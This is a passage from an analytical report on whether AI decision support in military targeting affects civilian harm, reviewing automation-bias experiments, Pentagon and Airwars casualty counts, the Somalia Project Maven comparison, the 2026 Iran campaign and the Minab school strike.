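| Background in AI, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

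The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did, at 3.9 per cent against 9.0 per cent. Both figures look low partly because they appear to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in about half of those. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice, the predicted rates were about twice as high.

Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups were much more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias, citing figures of 44.4 and 45.1 per cent. This conclusion looks doubtful. They say they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but they counted 516 rounds for the cadets. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, so only about 524 rounds would have included any AI advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the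 AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who gave the right answer, received the right advice and changed nothing would count as averse to algorithms. They themselves warn that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

The result on automation bias survives this problem. Wrong advice can only mislead somebody whose first answer was right, and the cadets' first answers were probably right more often, so they had more chances to be misled. (The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often people changed their answers overall: 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public in its tables, but 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in its text. Either way, the cadets did so much less.)

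The reason the cadets did better is less clear. The public scored 52 per cent in practice on a task with two possible answers, so many were close to guessing and had nothing to lose by taking advice. But the difference remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. They think military education helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. They did not test the same cadets before and after training. Chatbots also became common in the three years between the surveys, and the comparison group came from nine countries.

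The cadets' attitudes fit their behaviour. They were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and to see benefits in it, but more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people. Among the public, the share who agreed was 27 percentage points higher than the share who disagreed.

### Random advice about whom to kill

People deferred to the machine far more often in the drone-strike simulations reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The first experiment had 135 participants in a laboratory, and the second had 423 online. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants then saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its symbol,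 and participants said whether it had shown enemies or civilians. They rated their confidence, heard or read a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot's opinion was random. It contradicted the participant half the time, whatever the right answer was.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
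| Reversed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance hardly mattered in the online experiment. People changed their identification in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent of those with a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box. Participants showed some caution about killing, since they changed their identification less often if they had first identified the people in the image as civilians.

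With only two possible answers, it is sensible to change yours if you think the adviser is more accurate than you are. The online participants did think so. On average, they rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. They were wrong about the robot, and nothing corrected them, because the researchers never revealed which answers were right. The only clue was how often it disagreed with them. If a person is right with probability p and a robot with probability q, and their errors are independent, then:

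chance of disagreement = p × (1 − q) + q × (1 − p)

A person who is right 72 per cent of the time can be expected to disagree with a robot that is right 90 per cent of the time in about 32 per cent of rounds, and with a robot that is guessing in half of them. Few people would notice that difference over 12 rounds, and participants who were only about 55 per cent confident in their own answers could easily suppose that they were guessing themselves.

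These results are closer to those of the aircraft experiment than they look, because Horowitz and Kahn's figure of 23 per cent covers every round with advice, including those in which the adviser agreed. If people rarely changed their answer after agreement, as Holbrook and colleagues found, then they changed it in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements. The remaining gap may come from differences between the tasks. In the five easier rounds, people identifying aircraft could check the advice against the guide, while the drone participants always had only their memory of the image.

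### Military personnel who resisted the machine

In an Australian experiment, AI advice made no detectable difference to trainee officers' performance. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*) asked 81 trainees to act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, carrying a gun or a harmless object such as a camera. The trainees were allowed to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The trainees did about equally well with correct labels, wrong labels and no labels.

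So the labels, right or wrong, had no noticeable effect on the trainees' decisions, even where the trainees needed help. In one set of clips, they made many more mistakes when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. If the published coefficients come from a standard logistic model, they imply about 93 per cent correct decisions for the rifle and 29 per cent for the camera in the clearer footage. Accurate "camera" labels could have spared many of the civilians in the clips. Dobos and colleagues had warned that labels could be wrong, which may have led the trainees to ignore them. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

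Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky ran a much larger experiment for *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that the team found no evidence of automation bias. He argues that legal scholars have repeated the claim that people rubber-stamp machine advice so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence.

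This is the best evidence for the military's side, because the participants were military personnel and the task was approving strikes. But a preference for human sources does not show that people would catch a wrong recommendation. For example, if officers approved 80 per cent of the strikes analysts proposed and 70 per cent of those software proposed, they would trust the software less but could still approve most of its mistakes.

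Outside the military, results also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did the kind of work they normally do.

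Nearly all these experiments are consistent with the idea that people rely on a machine more when they are unsure of their own answer. Holbrook's participants were more likely to keep their answer when the robot disagreed if they had been confident in it. People who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers less than those who got none right. The Australian trainees could see the stranger and ignored the labels. An analyst in a real headquarters, looking down at the roof of a school or a militia post, may have little to go on except the database and the software. The drone simulation may therefore be the closer guide to decisions about buildings, even though its participants were civilians and Holbrook and colleagues did not design it to copy a military procedure.

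The experiments conflict on whether people trust machines more or less than they trust other people. The Israeli personnel preferred human sources, while the West Point cadets treated human and machine sources about equally. In the nine-country survey, a well-tested human was the most persuasive adviser, but an AI still in testing was more persuasive than a human still in testing.

### Proportionality without a machine

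Decisions about proportionality, unlike aircraft identification, have no correct answers to score them against. To judge whether AI improves or worsens these decisions, researchers first need to know how well people make them without it.

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested legal and moral experts from 11 countries, military officers from two countries, and laypeople. It examined whether participants agreed with one another, whether their judgements changed with the relevant facts, and whether they resisted common biases. Experts and officers responded well to the relevant facts, but laypeople did not. Training and experience therefore seem to help, although the researchers' overall verdict, as the title indicates, is that the rule provides unreliable protection.

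Officers who respond to the relevant facts may still disagree. Two officers may both become stricter as expected deaths rise, but one may stop approving strikes at three deaths and the other at twenty. Personal traits may also matter. A reader's comment at Schneier on Security, summarising the full Israeli paper, lists vengefulness towards the adversary, being male and conservative politics among the traits associated with higher approval of strikes.

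Software could make such decisions more consistent, but consistency can help or harm civilians. If four of ten officers would approve a particular strike, whether nearby civilians live depends partly on who is on duty. If all ten would follow a recommendation to refuse, the civilians are safe from that strike, but if all ten would follow a recommendation to approve, it goes ahead even when the officer on duty is one of the six who would otherwise have refused.

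A small study suggests that advice can change this kind of judgement. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Saving all the civilians would mean 6 million deaths, and sacrificing them all would mean 4 million. When the robot or human recommended minimising total deaths by sacrificing the civilians, 49 per cent of the cadets with the robot and 48 per cent of those with the human changed their choice.

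The adviser then recommended the opposite, accepting the loss of more soldiers to protect civilians. Of the 30 cadets who had already changed their answers, 28 changed them again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original answers. Some of these changes may have come from answering the same question three times, which the experiment could not rule out because every cadet received advice. Still, the cadets' judgements on how to value civilian lives were easy to shift, and advice from a machine shifted them about as well as advice from a person.

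### Remedies for over-reliance

Militaries could train people who receive machine advice, warn them, make them decide before they see the advice, or give them more information about it. Researchers have tested some of these remedies better than others.

The main evidence for training is the West Point results, which cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of the kind of person who becomes a cadet. A trial that randomly assigned some officers to a course on the software's errors would be more convincing, especially if it tested the officers again months later.

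Warnings have had inconsistent results. The Australian trainees knew that the labels might be wrong, and the labels had no detectable effect on them. Holbrook's robot also introduced itself as fallible, but most people still deferred to it when it contradicted them. A general warning does not help people identify which advice is wrong.

The aircraft and drone experiments already included one possible safeguard, which is to ask people for a judgement before showing them the advice. Holbrook's participants still abandoned their first answer in most cases where the advice disagreed with it. Answering first may still help somewhat, since those experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first and so could not test this. It also records what people thought beforehand, so a military could find out how often its software changes their minds and whether they were right to change them.

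Another option is to show people how reliable the advice is. Researchers came closest to testing this by describing the adviser as either well tested or still in testing. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the young members of the public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement, which it would be in normal life, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. People who take such labels seriously can be misled by labels that no longer apply, such as an accuracy score that was measured in a desert and is still displayed when the system is used over a town.

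Explanations reduced the Israeli participants' aversion to the software and, according to the abstract, led them to evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully. If explanations lead officers to approve more of the recommended strikes, civilians benefit only if the extra strikes are sound. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs push people to think critically and check the advice independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For example, a summary saying that a building has armed visitors and a radio mast gives an analyst reasons to agree, while a link to the dated original images lets the analyst check whether the visitors came last week or two years ago.

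People can also learn how far to trust a machine by seeing its results. In many civilian experiments, participants find out after each decision whether the machine was right, and they come to trust accurate machines more than inaccurate ones, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes. The equivalent for a targeting team would be learning what each bomb hit, including any civilians it killed.

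### How far the findings apply to strike teams

Students and online volunteers differ from strike teams in ways that could make the experiments' results too pessimistic. Targeting staff have relevant training, time to learn a system's habits, and colleagues and lawyers who may object. They also know that a mistake can kill people. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on human reliance on AI, warns that crowd workers may put in little effort and that about a third of the studies simulated the AI. The aircraft, drone and Australian experiments also simulated it.

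Other differences could make the experiments too optimistic. Real staff may work through the night under orders to keep up a high rate of strikes. Those conditions are closer to the ones in reports of over-reliance at Central Command and of 20-second approvals in Gaza. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in harder rounds, but those rounds combined less time with a more hidden aircraft. The difference in time was also only three seconds, which is weak evidence about the effects of a twelve-hour shift.

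People are also likely to catch a smaller share of the mistakes made by more accurate software, although such software may still cause fewer mistakes overall. About half the advice in the main aircraft and drone experiments was wrong, so participants had many chances to become suspicious. An analyst whose software is right 99 times in 100 may go a whole day without seeing a mistake. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

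In many civilian trust experiments, participants learn when they were wrong. Strike teams may never find out, so they may record a mistaken attack as a success and trust the machine's next recommendation a little more.

These experiments tested individuals who were free to refuse the advice. An officer has much less freedom in a unit that expects approval unless there is a clear reason to object. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation's leaders, not with the psychology of the person at the screen. They suggest testing this on teams. Shereshevsky thinks a deeper risk is that software could increase the number of strikes, even if officers approved only lawful ones.

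## What strike records show before and after AI

If AI makes targeting safer for civilians, records of strikes and deaths should eventually show it. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so outsiders cannot compare those strikes with the rest. The closest substitute is a study of Somalia that compares the two years before Project Maven arrived there with the two years after. Any such study depends on how deaths were counted. The Department of Defense and Airwars both count civilians killed by US strikes, and their totals for the same war can differ widely.

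### How the Pentagon counts

Congress requires the Department of Defense to report each year on the civilians its operations have killed or injured. The *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), which covers 2025, describes the method.

A case usually begins when a US unit, a news outlet, an aid group or somebody on social media reports harm to civilians. Staff establish the date and place and look for a US operation that could have caused the harm. They can recommend closing the case if they find none. Otherwise, people who had no direct part in the strike compare the allegation with video, intelligence, planning files and outside evidence. They accept the allegation if it is "more likely than not" that the operation killed or injured civilians.

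As written, this threshold is fairly generous to people who make allegations. If staff have some reason to believe that a strike killed a civilian, and no stronger reason to doubt it, they should accept the case. They will sometimes accept a false allegation, so the department tells them to watch for enemy disinformation.

Other parts of the method push the count down. For the three Yemen strikes in the report, the units involved interviewed no witnesses and visited no sites, because the area was contested. The department also leaves out people it believes took part in hostilities. If analysts mistake a farmer for a fighter and nobody corrects them afterwards, his death is recorded as a success and left out of the civilian count. The Intercept (2019) described a US assessment from Somalia that classed one of the dead as a terrorist, although that person apparently had no association with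 al-Shabaab, the armed Islamist group that US forces are fighting there.

Civilian casualty records can take years to correct. In March 2019 US Africa Command said that more than 100 strikes in Somalia since 2017 had killed no civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. A month later, after a year of denials recorded in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, it admitted that an April 2018 strike near El Burr had killed a woman and a child. In 2025, after civil society groups sent in new information, it reviewed the footage with new methods and added a teenage boy to the death toll.

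### How Airwars counts

Airwars starts from public sources. For Somalia, these include US and Somali news media, US military statements, reports by Amnesty International, government answers to freedom of information requests, and Somali Twitter, according to *Appendix A* (2023), a dataset on the website of UCLA's Promise Institute. Researchers give each incident a range of deaths and a grade for the quality of the evidence. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives these totals from 2007 to late 2025:

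| Grade | Meaning | Incidents | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or fair | A military accepted responsibility, or two or more credible sources reported harm near a likely strike | 37 | 91–167 |
| Weak | Only one source reported the harm | 25 | 89–98 |
| Contested | Sources disagree about who was responsible | 23 | 53–122 |
| Discounted | The dead were fighters, or somebody else was probably responsible | 14 | 11–20 |

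By then the US had confirmed five civilian deaths in Somalia. The lowest figure in the top row is 18 times that. But someone could also add up all four rows and report at least 244 alleged deaths, so anyone citing Airwars data has to specify which grades they include.

Airwars can overcount US strikes by attributing another country's strikes to the US. Kenya and Ethiopia have also bombed al-Shabaab, and Turkey's security partnership with Somalia has made responsibility harder to establish. *Appendix A* took 329 likely US airstrikes from Airwars, of which Africa Command had claimed 245, leaving about a quarter unclaimed. Some of those may be secret US strikes, and Airwars includes them so that the US cannot avoid scrutiny by staying silent. An analysis on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, defends that aim but warns that careless use of the data can mislead people about whether US strikes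 are rising or falling.

Airwars can also undercount, because there may be no public account of a civilian killed in a district without reporters. Local sources may get a dead person's status wrong, since relatives have reasons to call a fighter a civilian and officials have reasons to call a civilian a fighter.

### Yemen in 2025

The two methods produced different totals for the US campaign against the Houthis, the Iran-backed armed group that controls much of northern Yemen. US forces carried out more than 1,000 strikes over seven weeks in spring 2025. The department accepted that three of them had killed 153 civilians and injured 243, the only civilian deaths it acknowledged from any 2025 operation. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) puts the toll at 224 or more, in at least 30 incidents. Another monitor, the Yemen Data Project, counted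 at least 238 deaths.

When the department and Airwars examined the same strike, they largely agreed. For an attack on a house in Sanaa, the department counted five dead, and Airwars had initially found three or four. For the port of Ras Isa, the department counted 80 and Airwars at least 84. (For the third strike, on a detention centre for migrants in Saada, the department's table gives 68 killed and 47 injured, and its text reverses the two numbers. The total of 153 uses the table.)

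Most of the gap therefore seems to come from incidents the department had not accepted. In February 2026, ten months after the three strikes, Central Command was still assessing 15 others. Airwars had referred all three accepted cases to the military, which suggests that the official count would have been even lower without outside monitors.

The strikes on the port and the detention centre account for 148 of the 153 deaths in the official total for 2025, leaving five from all other strikes. Any effect of software is hard to detect from one year to the next when a single strike can kill more people than hundreds of others combined. The official total for 2024 was two deaths (Al-Monitor, 2026). Central Command already had Maven that year, so the rise from 2 to 153 reflects a new bombing campaign and two disastrous strikes in it, and provides very little evidence about AI's effect.

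The total also depends on whom the department counts as a civilian. It reported no civilian casualties from its 2025 attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, which killed more than 120 people, according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026). The Trump administration calls the dead "narcoterrorists". Counting them all as civilians would have nearly doubled the department's total for the year.

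### Britain's count for Iraq and Syria

Some US allies have reported almost no civilian deaths. During the battle of Mosul in 2017, Defence Secretary Michael Fallon said British aircraft had destroyed 750 targets in the city, yet Britain claimed its strikes had caused no civilian casualties. Airwars' director told Motherboard that something was clearly going wrong with British monitoring and that France was also a problem. In May 2018 the British government acknowledged a first civilian death, from a drone strike in Syria that March.

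The coalition as a whole admitted to about one civilian death for every 28 strikes. At that rate, attacks on 750 targets would have killed about 27 civilians. British crews may have been more careful than average or had easier targets. They may also have been lucky, because a few strikes cause most of the deaths. A government would also report zero deaths if it never learned who was inside the buildings.

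The coalition's policy is to treat all civilian casualties as the result of joint action and not to attribute them to any single nation. An outsider therefore cannot work out from the coalition's total how many of the deaths were Britain's.

### Somalia before and after Maven

According to the journalist Katrina Manson, Maven's computer vision reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars data to compare the two years on either side of that date. The Intercept published the same research as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The first two columns below show the main figures, which are summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026).

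| | Two years before | Two years after | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilian deaths, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Average deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 |

Deaths rose threefold because there were 2.4 times as many strikes and each strike killed 1.3 times as many people on average. If the average had stayed at 0.39 deaths per strike, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average accounts for about 19.

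Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. These figures support that conclusion, since deaths rose on every measure in the table. The Intercept's headline implies that AI caused the rise, although the article gives other causes. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but did not address the Somali figures, many of which predate Palantir's Maven Smart System.

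### Chance and the quality of the reports

With so few strikes, some of the difference could be chance. Airwars' published records help to test this because they list individual strikes. Nine airstrikes from the earlier period have reports of civilian harm, and their minimum figures add up to 25 dead and 8 injured, which matches the study's totals. For the later period, the summary gives only a rounded share, "more than 1 in 5" of 153 strikes. That would be between 31 and 38 strikes if the share was below 1 in 4.

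A standard test (chi-squared) can be used to compare 9 out of 64 with 31 to 38 out of 153. If the true risk had been the same in both periods, a gap at least this wide would appear between 8 and 28 per cent of the time, depending on the count used. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5 per cent before they rule out chance. The share of strikes that harmed civilians may have risen, but there are too few strikes in the data to establish that.

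The average number of deaths per strike is even less robust. One alleged strike near the village of Basra in August 2018 reportedly killed at least ten members of one family. Excluding it would lower the later average to 0.45 and halve the increase.

The evidence for individual deaths also differed between the two periods. Airwars lists about 40 airstrikes in the first ten months after Maven's arrival, 11 of them with reported civilian harm. Their minimum death tolls add up to 35. Here are the deaths by grade:

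| | Two years before Maven | First ten months after |
|---|---|---|
| Airstrikes | 64 | about 40 |
| Deaths graded confirmed or fair | 20 | 7 |
| Deaths graded weak | 3 | 4 |
| Deaths graded contested | 2 | 24 |

The average for better-supported deaths alone fell from 0.31 per strike to 0.18. The increase in those ten months came almost entirely from contested incidents, in which someone other than US forces may have been responsible. In January 2018, for example, US troops accompanied Somali soldiers who rescued about 30 boys from al-Shabaab. Gunfire, reportedly from the Somali side, killed four or five children and a teacher. Airwars classes the event as an airstrike, but software that labels drone video is unlikely to have contributed much to those deaths.

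A death with a low grade may still have happened. For example, responsibility for the alleged strike near Basra is contested, but Airwars lists 12 victims by name. The remaining 14 months, which account for about 44 of the 79 deaths, may also differ. But the grades make it risky to treat the evidence as equally good in both periods.

Reporters also investigated the later strikes more closely. Field visits by journalists were the source for 14 of the 35 recorded deaths in the first ten months after Maven arrived, compared with 2 of the 25 in the two years before. If more reporters visit strike sites, the recorded death count will go up even if the strikes stay the same.

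The totals also leave out raids that involved only ground troops. In August 2017, US and Somali soldiers reportedly killed ten civilians, three of them children, at a farm in Bariire. Adding that raid would bring the earlier total to 35. Deadly raids also took place after Maven arrived, including one in Leego that reportedly killed four people, so a full count would raise both totals.

### The looser rules of 2017

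The main rival explanation for the rise is a rule change months before Maven. Under President Obama, a strike outside an active war zone had to pass an elaborate White House approval process. Commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. In March 2017 the Trump administration designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which let commanders order strikes there without asking the White House.

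It is less clear how far the standard for protecting civilians changed. General Thomas Waldhauser, then head of Africa Command, told journalists that he would keep the near-certainty test for civilian harm, according to Bureau of Investigative Journalism reporting archived by Airwars. The Intercept reported that the rules were loosened and that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes. Both accounts could be right, because an officer in the field may apply the same test less strictly than a committee in Washington that has to sign off on every strike.

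The new rules had no immediate effect on the number of strikes, which began to climb only in July 2017. The study's "before" period can therefore be split in two at that month. According to Airwars' records, about 34 of the period's 64 strikes came in July 2017 or later, after the rule change but before Maven could have made much difference.

| | Strikes | Strikes per month | Strikes with reported harm | Deaths, at least | Deaths per strike |
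|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 to June 2017 | about 30 | 1.6 | 3 | 3 | 0.10 |
| July to mid-December 2017 | about 34 | 6.2 | 6 | 22 | 0.65 |
| Two years after Maven's arrival | 153 | 6.4 | 31–38 (reconstructed) | 79 | 0.52 |

US forces were carrying out about six strikes a month when Maven arrived, and they continued at about that rate. Twenty-two of the 25 deaths in the "before" period happened in its last five and a half months. Most of the apparent rise in the two-year comparison therefore came before Maven arrived, so AI cannot have caused that part.

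Deaths per strike fell from 0.65 to 0.52 after Maven was introduced. This is weak evidence that Maven helped, because the 22 deaths in the earlier period came from only six strikes, one of which killed seven people. The share of strikes with reported harm rose from 18 per cent to between 20 and 25 per cent. Neither change is large enough to show that Maven reduced or increased harm.

Other things happened in 2017 besides the rule change. In October an al-Shabaab truck bomb killed more than 350 people in Mogadishu, and ten US strikes followed within about a month. In November US forces also began attacking the local branch of Islamic State in the northern mountains. The Intercept adds that the military came to rely more on private contractors. Any of these could have affected the number of strikes, where they landed and how many civilians lived nearby.

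### Which strikes used AI

The study also treats every strike after December 2017 as if AI had contributed to it, because nobody outside the military knows which ones it influenced. If Maven contributed to one strike in five and doubled the risk to civilians in those strikes, the overall share of strikes that harmed civilians would rise only from 14 to 17 per cent, or about four extra harmful strikes out of 153. If Maven halved the risk, there would be about two fewer. Either effect would be too small to distinguish from the war's ordinary fluctuations.

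Even a figure of one strike in five may be too high for the early months, because analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the first algorithms. The date Maven arrived at the airbase is therefore a poor guide to when it started to affect decisions. A better study would use the date analysts began to rely on it, if the military has a record of that.

The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Journalists can sometimes establish it for a single event, as Manson did for the 2019 Barisha strike in Syria, but strikes in which AI's role becomes public are likely to be unusual.

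Repeating the comparison with today's much better software would be harder. US forces carried out at least 104 airstrikes in Somalia from January through November 2026, a record according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). But Africa Command stopped including casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in its strike announcements in 2025. It was still issuing separate quarterly reports that August, when it announced that it had received no new allegations in the first three months of the year (U.S. Africa Command 2025).

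### Iran in 2026

The war with Iran involved far more strikes than the campaign in Somalia, and staff used AI on a much larger scale. By the US count, the campaign that began on 28 February hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. In May, Admiral Cooper told the Senate Armed Services Committee that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions". It concerned the strike on the school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

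Taken at face value, this is the military's best statistical case. If Minab had been the only strike to harm civilians, there would have been about one civilian death for every 90 munitions. The department's own figures for Yemen a year earlier come to about one death for every seven strikes. A strike can use several munitions, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but even at three munitions per strike, the rate in Iran would be about a quarter of the rate in Yemen. Such a fall would fit the official view that US targeting has improved. According to Airwars, Hegseth told Congress in the same month that "no country on planet Earth" takes more measures to minimise civilian harm.

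But Cooper gave the number of open Central Command investigations, which is different from the number of strikes that harmed civilians. According to The Intercept, Airwars recorded reports of civilian harm every day from the start of the war until the 8 April ceasefire. The monitors have logged hundreds of incidents. The World Health Organization put the death toll in Iran at 3,375, which includes deaths from Israeli strikes and does not separate out civilians.

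Central Command may also lack the staff to investigate allegations. Officials told The Intercept that its civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and one official asked how that person would get through hundreds of Iranian cases before finishing with Yemen. A military that investigates fewer allegations will confirm fewer deaths, so its strikes will look more precise in official records. Human Rights Watch (2026) expects the official figure to be higher for 2026 than for 2025.

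The independent figures are also uncertain, because Israel was bombing Iran at the same time and for many incidents Airwars cannot tell which country was responsible. In a hypothetical case where monitors log 300 incidents and attribute 100 to the US and 80 to Israel, the US total could be anywhere from 100 to 220. That range is too wide to show whether US strikes became safer after a change in software, although even 100 incidents would far exceed the single inquiry that Cooper reported.

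The targets also differed. Many sites in Iran were military bases and missile launchers, while nearly all of the acknowledged deaths in Yemen occurred at a port and a detention centre. A lower rate in Iran could mean that analysts made better decisions or that more of the targets were in unpopulated places.

### What a sound comparison would require

The military already has, or could collect, most of the data needed to test its claim that AI reduces civilian harm. For each strike, it would have to record whether AI helped to find or check the target, which version staff used and what it contributed. It would also need to record the type of target, the rules in force, the number of civilians nearby and the expected casualties. Investigators would then have to examine the results of every strike in the same way, whether or not an outsider had complained. Otherwise, strikes that attract reporters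 will seem more harmful than those that do not.

Researchers could then compare strikes made with and without AI on similar targets in the same months, so that they would not mistake the effect of a policy change for an effect of software. The comparison could still mislead, because staff might use AI mainly when a target appears suddenly, and such strikes are riskier anyway. Maven's introduction could help with this, because some commands got the software years before others. Researchers could check whether civilian harm fell in each command after Maven arrived, using the commands that did not yet have it to account for changes that affected everyone.

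A comparison also needs enough strikes. If AI halved the share of strikes that harm civilians, from 1 in 7 to 1 in 14, researchers would need about 290 strikes with AI and 290 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual threshold for statistical significance. For a smaller improvement, from 1 in 7 to 1 in 10, they would need about 900 of each. Somalia had too few strikes for a clear answer, with 64 before Maven and 153 after. The Iran campaign had easily enough, and the Pentagon could publish the totals without revealing any targets.

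## What investigated strikes show about data and checking

To find out why a missile hit a particular building, investigators have to trace the target back through the databases and the people who handled it, because totals of strikes and deaths cannot explain it. The fullest public account of this kind concerns the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, which US missiles hit on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. In September the Pentagon had still not released its inquiry, so most of what is known about the causes comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

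### From naval base to school

The two-storey building once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Satellite pictures examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the dividing wall to 2015 and describes a play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. A clinic on the same site got its own wall in 2022 or 2023.

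The US target database was out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains it, and each site has a number and an office responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the office responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea.

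In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool wasn't linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its database entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. Old entries were a familiar problem, and in Syria in the mid-2010s some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

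As the war approached, planners added hundreds of locations to the thousands already on file. Three sources told CNN that the target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officers ignored the warnings for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). The DIA passed the school building to Central Command coded as military, and officers there produced the coordinates. One person told the Post that the file listed the building as a factory. Another said the target list included an arms depot in the same area.

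When the bombing of Iran began that morning, the school phoned parents to collect their children. One father told the Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting outside for his sons, aged 7 and 8, when the first missile hit, though the provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45. Both boys died. The weapons seem to have hit their intended targets. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in satellite imagery, said pictures taken afterwards showed "very precise targeting", with almost every building in the compound hit. According to NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported*, the clinic was one of the buildings hit.

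Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 182. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) cites Bloomberg's investigation for a count of more than 150, at least 123 of them children. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) reports that Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had died. NPR took a total of 165 from Iranian state media, while the New York Times and the Post cited Iranian officials and state media for at least 175. CNN attributed the highest figure, 168 children and 14 teachers, to state media too. But *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, gives 168 as the total for all civilians, so somebody may have mistaken a total for a count of children.

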